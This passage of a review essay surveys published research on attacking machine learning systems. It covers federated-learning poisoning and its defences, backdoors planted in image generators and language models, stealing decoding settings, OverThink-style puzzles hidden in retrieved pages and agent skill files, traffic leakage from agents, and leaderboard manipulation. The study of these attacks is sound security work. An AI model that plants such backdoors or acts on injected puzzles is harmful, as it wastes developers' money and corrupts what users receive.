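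Norm bounding also takes little computation because the server checks each update only once. Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, about 12.5 million comparisons in a round with 5,000 clients. Limiting how much data each client can contribute was enough to stop attackers who only supply bad data.

The paper is less convincing when it calls plain averaging "highly robust". Its figures for the handwriting task are inconsistent. The introduction gives the losses quoted earlier, ten points from malicious updates and two from bad data, but the results section gives about two and five respectively. The accuracy measure is also a problem because it records the highest accuracy the model reaches during training. Under plain averaging, a single malicious update can wreck the model, but its best accuracy from before that update still counts.

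In the handwriting test, the server picked 50 of 34,000 clients in each of 500 rounds. With 0.01% of clients malicious, it would have picked a malicious one only two or three times. The company in the example above would pick one about every ten rounds, so plain averaging would have little time to learn anything between attacks. Picking more clients per round also made this attack stronger in the experiments. The evidence therefore supports using norm bounding much more strongly than using no defence.

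Shejwalkar and colleagues found that for small groups of banks or hospitals, bad data from a few customers or patients had no effect, even with plain averaging. They did not test malicious updates in this setting because they thought contracts and the risk of prosecution made such an attack unlikely. They may be right, but if one bank in a group of ten were compromised, 10% of the clients would be malicious, which is enough for the attacks to work in the laboratory.

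### Voting with rankings

Another way to limit attackers is to have clients send rankings instead of numbers of their own choosing, as Mozaffari, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021) proposed in *FRL*. USENIX Security published the work in 2023 as *Every Vote Counts*.

The server creates a neural network with random weights that never change. Training consists of choosing which connections to keep, since a large random network usually contains a smaller one that works well. Each client ranks the connections by how useful they are on its own data. The server adds up the clients' rankings and keeps, for example, the top half of the connections.

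Suppose there are six connections and each client gives them from 0 to 5 points. After three clients, the totals are A 2, B 12, C 3, D 11, E 8 and F 9, so the server keeps B, D and F. A malicious fourth client can change the gap between two connections by at most five points, which is not enough to replace B with A. But E is only one point behind F, so if the attacker gives E five points and F none, E replaces F, 13 points to 9.

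On CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients, 10% of them malicious, the ranking system's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, while accuracy fell to 56.3% with the trimmed mean and 58.8% with Multi-Krum. With 20% malicious, the ranking system reached 69.5% and the other two were below 26%. The ranking system also reduced the data each client had to upload by about a third.

The attacker in these tests reversed the whole ranking, which wastes most of the vote on connections far from the cut-off. In *Not All Edges are Equally Robust*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) instead targeted close contests such as E and F, and reported an overall "attack impact" of 53%, 3.7 times that of earlier attacks. This weakens the claim that the ranking system is robust by design. It is weaker evidence about production systems, because Gong and colleagues assumed that 20% of the clients in each round were malicious. With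 one malicious client in 10,000, only contests that were almost exactly tied could change.

### Invented clients

The 2022 conclusion also assumes that the company can tell real clients from fake ones. If it can't, an attacker can run thousands of imitation phones on ordinary computers instead of breaking into real phones. In *Fake or Compromised?*, Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) found that researchers had split into two camps over this. One studied small numbers of real clients under an attacker's control, usually below 1% of all clients, and the other studied large numbers of fake clients, usually above 10%. The two camps' results seemed to contradict each other because they described different systems.

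Fake clients are easy to create, but they have no real data, so the attacker cannot easily estimate what an honest update looks like. Mozaffari and colleagues therefore tested a mixed attack, in which the attacker takes over a few real devices, trains an image generator on their data, and gives the generated images to the fake clients. The fake clients can then produce updates that resemble honest ones closely enough to get past the server's rule.

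They priced the attacks by assuming that an attacker can rent hacked devices for $1 each and that one in a hundred runs the target app. Their CIFAR-10 system had 1,000 clients and used the median. With about 20% of clients malicious, the results were:

| Attack | Cost | Model's accuracy under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 251 invented clients | $251 | 32.8 |
| 1 real client and 249 invented | $250 | 13.3 |
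| 5 real clients and 244 invented | $500 | 11.5 |
| 200 real clients | $20,000 | 10.6 |

Random guessing would score 10%, so the attacker could make the model almost useless for $250. The single real client had only one picture of an aeroplane and none from three of the ten classes. Norm bounding protected the model better in a test with 10% malicious clients, where the $500 mixture reduced accuracy to 44.8% and the $10,000 attack with real clients reduced it to 41.7%.

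These prices are for a system with 1,000 clients. An attacker would need 250,000 fake clients to make up 20% of a system with a million honest ones, and a company that checks whether its clients are genuine devices should notice them. Mozaffari and colleagues accept that Gboard and Siri have such protection. A smaller app built on someone else's federated learning software may lack it, which would make the cheap attack realistic.

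Many published defences have not had a demanding test. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), which Houmansadr co-wrote, surveyed 50 papers on defences and identified six common evaluation errors. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits so easy to learn that models do well on it even under attack. About 40% used simplistic attacks, such as swapping labels. Other errors included using a slow training method and testing only small groups of clients.

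The earlier ranking study shows how misleading MNIST can be. With 20% of clients malicious, Multi-Krum lost less than one percentage point on MNIST but 59 points on CIFAR-10. Khan and colleagues also used 20% malicious clients as the default in their own tests, to allow comparison with earlier work. That setting is sensible for comparing defences, but it does not show whether a phone company needs one.

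A better attack could still change the 2022 result. *PoisonedFL* (2024) attributes the weakness of earlier attacks to malicious clients pushing in different directions from round to round, which partly cancels the damage. Its attack pushes in a consistent direction. The 5,000-round test in 2022 used attacks that chose a new direction each round, so it may have underestimated the damage from slow, steady poisoning.

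### Backdoors and small amounts of poison

The 2022 result does not cover backdoors, where the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger. Shejwalkar and colleagues concentrated on untargeted attacks because these affect every user and a small loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. They acknowledged that attackers can use mislabelled data to plant a backdoor in federated learning despite the best defences. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) had pointed out that an attacker with a narrow goal may need fewer malicious clients.

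One likely reason is that honest clients' data counteract an untargeted attack but not a backdoor. If a few malicious clients label cats as dogs, thousands of correctly labelled cats correct the error. But honest clients have no pictures of cats with a small purple square, so if the malicious clients label those as dogs, no other training data correct the error.

Outside federated learning, an attacker may be able to corrupt a model without controlling any devices. In *The Perils of Learning From Unlabeled Data* (2023), Shejwalkar, Lyu and Houmansadr attacked semi-supervised learning, in which a model trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, guessing the missing labels as it goes. Developers often collect the unlabelled examples from the web without checking them. The attacker adds a pattern to some of the unlabelled pictures of one class. The model guesses their class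 correctly and learns to associate the pattern with that class. Poisoning 0.2% of the unlabelled data was enough to make the model misclassify more than 80% of test pictures that carried the pattern. The attacker had to get pictures into the collection but did not need to know the training method.

Naseh, Roh, Bagdasarian and Houmansadr planted a different kind of backdoor in *Backdooring Bias (B²) into Stable Diffusion Models* (2025). Their triggers were combinations of ordinary words, so users could activate the backdoor without knowing it. The image generator then added a bias chosen by the attacker, while the picture still matched the rest of the request. They estimated that the attack costs $10 to $15. A user who sees one such picture has little reason to suspect anything, and the developer's usual quality tests are unlikely to include the right combination of words. The attack works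 only if the developer fine-tunes the generator on the attacker's examples or uses a copy the attacker has already fine-tuned.

For language models, even the percentage of poisoned data may be the wrong thing to measure. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up about 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. The backdoor in the main experiment only made the models produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, and more complex behaviour may need more documents. Still, publishing 250 web pages is far easier than taking over 100,000 phones, and developers should not expect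 to protect a model by adding more clean text.

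## Attacks on language models, image generators and agents in use

Someone with no influence over a model's training may still be able to exploit it in use. Most attackers in these studies have only a customer account, control of a web page the model reads, a view of network traffic or a vote in a public ranking.

### Working out a model's decoding settings

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and a separate decoding algorithm picks one. The simplest algorithm always picks the most probable token. Others pick at random after adjusting the probabilities. A temperature below 1 makes likely tokens likelier. Top-k sampling allows only the *k* most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling allows the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*.

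A company that builds a writing tool on someone else's model may pay people to compare samples before it chooses the decoding settings, which control how the model picks each word. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models* that comparing nine configurations this way could cost $63,000. The paper, which won a distinguished paper award at the CCS security conference, presents an attack that recovers the settings from ordinary outputs.

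The attacker sends the same prompt thousands of times and counts which token comes next. Suppose the underlying model gives "doors" a probability of 0.4 and "eyes" 0.1, a ratio of 4, but the service writes "doors" 16 times as often as "eyes". The temperature τ is then

τ = ln(*p*₁/*p*₂) / ln(*p*₁′/*p*₂′) = ln 4 / ln 16 = 0.5

where *p* stands for the model's own probabilities and *p*′ for the observed frequencies. The formula still works if the service also uses top-k or nucleus sampling, because these scale both frequencies equally. To find *k*, the attacker counts how many different tokens ever appear. Nucleus sampling discards the unlikely tokens and scales up the rest, so if a token with probability 0.4 appears half the time, *p* is about 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

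With 10,000 queries per estimate, estimates of GPT-3's temperature were off by at most 0.005 on average. Naseh and colleagues allowed 400,000 queries of five tokens each for the worst case, a service that combines top-k and nucleus sampling. At the time, these two million tokens cost $0.80 for GPT-3 Ada, $1 for Babbage, $4 for Curie and $40 for Davinci. OpenAI did not offer top-k sampling, so attacking a product built on its service should have cost less.

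The attacker also needs the underlying model's probabilities for the two most likely tokens. OpenAI's interface supplied these in 2023, and an attacker could otherwise approximate them by running the same base model. The researchers tested the attack on GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-Neo with settings they had chosen themselves, not on a commercial product. OpenAI has since retired all four GPT-3 models. Current reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, are probably harder to attack this way because their hidden reasoning differs between queries, which changes the probabilities of the first visible token. A provider can also distort the attacker's token counts by occasionally swapping a token for another likely one. With a 10% chance of a swap, the attack estimated a temperature of 0.8 as 0.92, and the text scored slightly lower on an automatic measure of fluency.

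### Making a model reason for too long

Providers charge developers for the tokens a model spends on reasoning, even when they hide those tokens. A customer with a flat subscription has little reason to notice excess tokens. In *OverThink*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) placed time-consuming puzzles in text of the kind that a RAG system retrieves. The model solves the puzzles and answers the user's question as usual, but the extra reasoning increases the developer's bill.

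The attacker first needs a puzzle that makes the model use many reasoning tokens, and puzzles that people find hard don't always do this. Three models used an average of 8,923 reasoning tokens on problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad and 21,080 on Sudoku. Kumar and colleagues suggest that models reason longest on tasks with many small, checkable steps, because they keep going back to correct errors. The researchers mostly used Markov decision processes, in which the model had to calculate the long-run reward of moving between a few states. A language model then wrote variations, and those that made the target model use the most tokens served as examples for the next round. The attacker also has to give the model a harmless-looking reason to solve the puzzle, such as adding a certain word to the answer if the result is above 7. When the instructions were poorly written,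 the model treated them as suspicious or took shortcuts.

In one example, a user asked what year the first human landed on Mars. The model normally used 384 tokens to answer, but it used 10,624 when the retrieved Wikipedia article began with a puzzle. In both cases, it correctly answered that nobody has landed there.

The table shows the average number of reasoning tokens per question for six of the nine models in the main test. FreshQA has questions about facts that may change, and SQuAD has questions about short Wikipedia passages.

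| Model | FreshQA: normal | FreshQA: attacked | SQuAD: normal | SQuAD: attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 (13×) | 160 | 7,440 (46×) |
| o3-mini | 560 | 2,180 (4×) | 140 | 4,900 (35×) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 550 | 3,190 (6×) | 220 | 4,450 (20×) |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 (6×) | 150 | 2,940 (20×) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 (13×) | 160 | 6,120 (39×) |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 (5×) | 140 | 2,870 (20×) |

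The first version of the paper, from February 2025, reported increases in reasoning of up to 18 times on FreshQA and 46 times on SQuAD. The corresponding figures in the 2026 version are 13 and 46 for a general puzzle that fits any page. A puzzle written for one particular page had a larger effect on FreshQA, where it increased GPT-5's reasoning 27.7 times.

The puzzle added roughly 7,000 tokens to o1's reasoning on both datasets, but the relative increase was larger on SQuAD, at 46 times, because its questions are easier and need less reasoning to begin with. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, the reasoning cost of a SQuAD question rises from 0.16 cents to 7.4 cents. If a bank's assistant answered 100,000 such questions a month from a poisoned page, its reasoning bill would rise from $160 to $7,440.

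Answers to factual questions stayed about as accurate as before, but accuracy fell more on harder tasks. On murder mysteries that require several steps of deduction, eight of the nine models lost between 2 and 14 percentage points. A developer who tracks accuracy might notice that drop.

The attacker needs to control a page that the system reads, but does not need access to the target model. Puzzles developed on o1 increased DeepSeek-R1's reasoning 12-fold, slightly more than puzzles developed on DeepSeek-R1 itself. However, the researchers put the puzzles directly into the models' input. They did not measure how often a search program would retrieve a poisoned page, or how long a puzzle would stay on a site such as Wikipedia before an editor removed it.

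The 2026 version adds attacks on coding agents, hiding puzzles in program files, README files and "skills", which are instruction files that agents load for particular tasks. Poisoned skills increased reasoning 12.7 times in OpenCode running Kimi K2.6, 4.3 times in Codex with GPT-5.4 and 2.8 times in Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. The paper's abstract gives a maximum of 17 times. The Claude Code figure understates the total increase because its other output also rose, from about 2,500 to 10,500 tokens. The finished programs still passed all their tests. Agents sometimes wrote extra programs to solve the puzzle.

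Newer models are no more resistant than older ones. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, used 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7.

Three products for detecting malicious prompts flagged none of the puzzles, which contain nothing forbidden. Having another model rewrite the retrieved text worked better. It cut reasoning to half the normal amount for general puzzles and to 1.5 times the normal amount for tailored ones, but accuracy fell from 60% to 50% and 40% respectively. Filtering out irrelevant text also stopped the tailored puzzles from increasing the bill, but it lowered accuracy more than rewriting did. Kumar and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, monitoring the reasoning for unrelated work and setting a reasoning budget based only on the user's question. A strict budget would limit the bill, but a model that uses it all on the puzzle may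 never reach an answer.

### Charging agents for access

A website can use the same imbalance against agents that overload it or copy its content. In *Throttling Web Agents Using Reasoning Gates* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025), a site makes an agent solve a word puzzle before letting it in. The first letters of the answers to the clues spell a word. In one easy puzzle, the answers are *Iliad*, stratification, line, ethnography and sociology, which spell "isles". The site prepares its puzzles in advance with a language model and only has to compare the agent's answer with the stored word.

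For the hardest puzzles, o3-mini used about 4,900 tokens to write one and DeepSeek-R1 used about 46,000 to solve it. The paper reports a ratio of 9.2 between solving and writing, the highest for any model, and an average of 6.4 for reasoning models. At $10 per million tokens, each puzzle would cost the site about 5 cents and the agent 46 cents. Using a new puzzle for each of a million pages would be expensive for both the scraper and the site. Reusing puzzles would save the site money but let attackers store the answers. Kumar and colleagues accept that generating puzzles still costs too much for widespread use and expect large companies to supply them as a service.

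The gates slow agents down but don't keep them out. Agents running o3-mini or o3 got through every time, taking between 17 seconds and five minutes on average, depending on the model and the connection. Only two of ten people succeeded without the internet and six of ten with it, after about 11 minutes. Hiring people to solve the puzzles is therefore impractical for a scraper, but a site also needs another way to admit human visitors, such as an account. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, and a newer model that could solve the puzzles with fewer or cheaper tokens would reduce an attacker's costs.

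### What an agent's network traffic reveals

People who want privacy may run a research agent on their own computer so that no AI company sees their questions, but the agent still has to visit websites. In *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025) applied traffic analysis, one of Houmansadr's older subjects, to these visits. Encryption hides the pages from an internet provider or an employer, but usually not the names of the sites, the order and times of the visits or the amount of data. A research agent may visit 70 to 140 sites for one question, which gives the observer far more data than a person's browsing would.

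The observer first runs similar agents on known questions and records the sites they visit. The observer then gives a language model five of these examples and the list of sites from the target's connection, and asks the model to guess the target's question. A list with several clinics and a depression support forum would suggest a question about mental health, even if the observer never saw a page.

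Jeong and colleagues had GPT-4 score the guesses from 0 to 1 on 20 test questions. The guesses scored 0.77 for the purpose of the question and 0.735 for the kind of source it called for. These scores are the basis of the best-known figure, "over 73%", which is not the share of words the observer recovered. The guesses scored lower for the specific subject, at 0.52, and on a separate rating of overall similarity, at 0.415. An observer would often learn roughly what someone was researching but sometimes miss the details. Knowing the exact times of visits did not consistently help, so most of the information seems to come from the names of the sites.

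The researchers also simulated a week of questions from fictional people, using profiles from an existing dataset that listed 32 traits for each person. The observer inferred up to 19 traits, but more commonly 12 to 14, with a score above 0.7. Health insurance status scored 0.98 and veteran status 0.90. These results are harder to apply to real people, because the researchers deliberately wrote some of each person's traits into the questions. An observer could also do well on veteran status by always guessing "no".

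The agents were GPT Researcher, AutoGen and Browser-Use. A small test on OpenAI's Deep Research gave similar results, but Deep Research runs on OpenAI's servers, so a user's internet provider would not see the sites it visits. The user has to trust OpenAI with the question instead.

Running five decoy questions alongside the real one lowered the score for purpose from 0.77 to 0.565 and overall similarity from 0.415 to 0.175, but it requires five extra research sessions. Visiting fewer sites may be a defence that uses fewer resources. When the agent visited only 10% of the sites, the score for purpose was 0.61, and a language model rated its reports as highly as before. Jeong and colleagues consider a VPN or an anonymity network such as Tor the only strong protection, though a VPN provider can see the sites.

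### Manipulating public rankings

Developers often choose a model from a public leaderboard. On some leaderboards for image generators, visitors compare two pictures made from the same prompt and vote for the better one, with the generators' names hidden so that nobody can vote for a favourite. Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, found that the generators can be identified from the pictures.

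The attacker, who knows which generators are in the ranking, sends the displayed prompt to each of them and collects several pictures. An image encoder turns every picture, including the leaderboard's, into a list of numbers that represents its content and style. The attacker averages the lists for each generator and picks the generator whose average is closest to the list for the leaderboard's picture. This works because a generator's pictures for one prompt resemble each other more than they resemble other generators' pictures.

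The attacker's first guess at which generator made a picture was right about 87% of the time in a test with 19 generators and 280 prompts from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards* (Naseh, Peng and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 22 generators and more than 150,000 pictures and reached 91% accuracy, where a random guess would be right less than 5% of the time. The attacker does not need to choose the prompt or train a classifier.

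In the earlier test, accuracy levelled off at 10 to 15 pictures per generator. With 22 generators, an attacker would need 220 to 330 pictures for each new prompt, which would cost about $9 to $13 at an assumed four cents a picture. Naseh and colleagues cite a study of language model leaderboards in which a few hundred well-placed votes substantially raised a model's rank. If image leaderboards are similar, an attack might cost a few thousand dollars, which a company could easily afford. But the researchers did not cast votes on a live leaderboard, so they did not test whether its operator would notice. They suggest that operators look for unusual voting patterns, since changing the prompts would not help much.

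A high rank can also help an attacker spread a tampered model. *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025), by Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues, including Houmansadr, presents TrojanClimb, a method for planting harmful behaviour in a model while keeping it high on leaderboards. If a leaderboard uses a fixed test, the attacker can train the model on the test questions. On leaderboards that rank models by votes, the attacker can identify the model's outputs and vote for them. The researchers applied the method to models that write text, produce speech, generate images or convert text into numbers for search. If the bank's RAG system used a tampered search model, the attacker might influence which documents the bank's assistant reads.

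The attacker needs only a model good enough for the bank to download, not access to the bank. As with any other backdoor, testing the model's ordinary performance may not reveal it. How far such a model would spread depends on how much developers rely on rankings and what other checks they make. An experiment on the models alone cannot measure these factors.

### Cars, robots and browsing agents

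Attacks on reasoning could be more dangerous when a model controls a machine. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is a driving model that takes in camera images. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) explains that one part of the model writes out its reasoning and another then produces the car's trajectory. *ReasonBreak* (2026) tested attacks in simulation, with success rates of up to 89% against the reasoning and up to 72% against the trajectory.

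The 89% figure is for attacks that changed how Alpamayo 1 described relations in the scene, which took about seven queries on average. Overall, attacks on the content of the models' reasoning succeeded 84% of the time against Alpamayo 1 and 42% against Alpamayo 1.5. Attempts to slow the models down succeeded 25% and 10% of the time, respectively.

Attacks that changed Alpamayo 1's reasoning did not necessarily make its driving more dangerous. Its collision rate under those attacks was 7.7%, slightly lower than without them. Attacks on its trajectory succeeded only 34% of the time but raised the collision rate by 5.8 percentage points, to 15.6%. Someone who reads the model's explanation after an accident could therefore be misled about why the car acted as it did.

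A simulation can show that a model has a weakness and whether a newer version is less vulnerable, but it cannot measure the risk of a crash on a real road. There, the attack has to work as the car moves and the light changes, and other safety systems may intervene. An attacker with a copy of the model could run the necessary queries in advance, but would still have to reproduce the successful input outside the laboratory.

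*Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems* (2026) extends slowdown attacks to robots that read text in their surroundings. The strongest effects came from text that combined a numerical problem, an ethical dilemma and instructions on how to reason and format the answer. Ordinary text did not reliably slow the robots down. A delay that would only annoy a chatbot's user could matter more in a robot that has to react to people nearby. Houmansadr's group has also studied audio jailbreaks, which use sound input to get a model to answer requests it should refuse.

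*Persuasion Propagation* (2026) studies agents that browse and write code, and tests whether persuading them of something changes how they carry out a later, unrelated task. Persuasion during a task had weak and inconsistent effects. When the prompt instead stated a belief at the start, agents made 26.9% fewer searches on average than agents with a neutral prompt.

That difference is large enough to matter to someone who relies on an agent for thorough research, but fewer searches do not necessarily mean worse answers. In the leakage study, agents' reports stayed about as good with a tenth of the sites. An average change in searches also does not show that an attacker could make an agent take a particular harmful action. An outsider who owns a web page can try to persuade an agent as it works, but this had little effect, and the outsider usually cannot write the agent's starting prompt.
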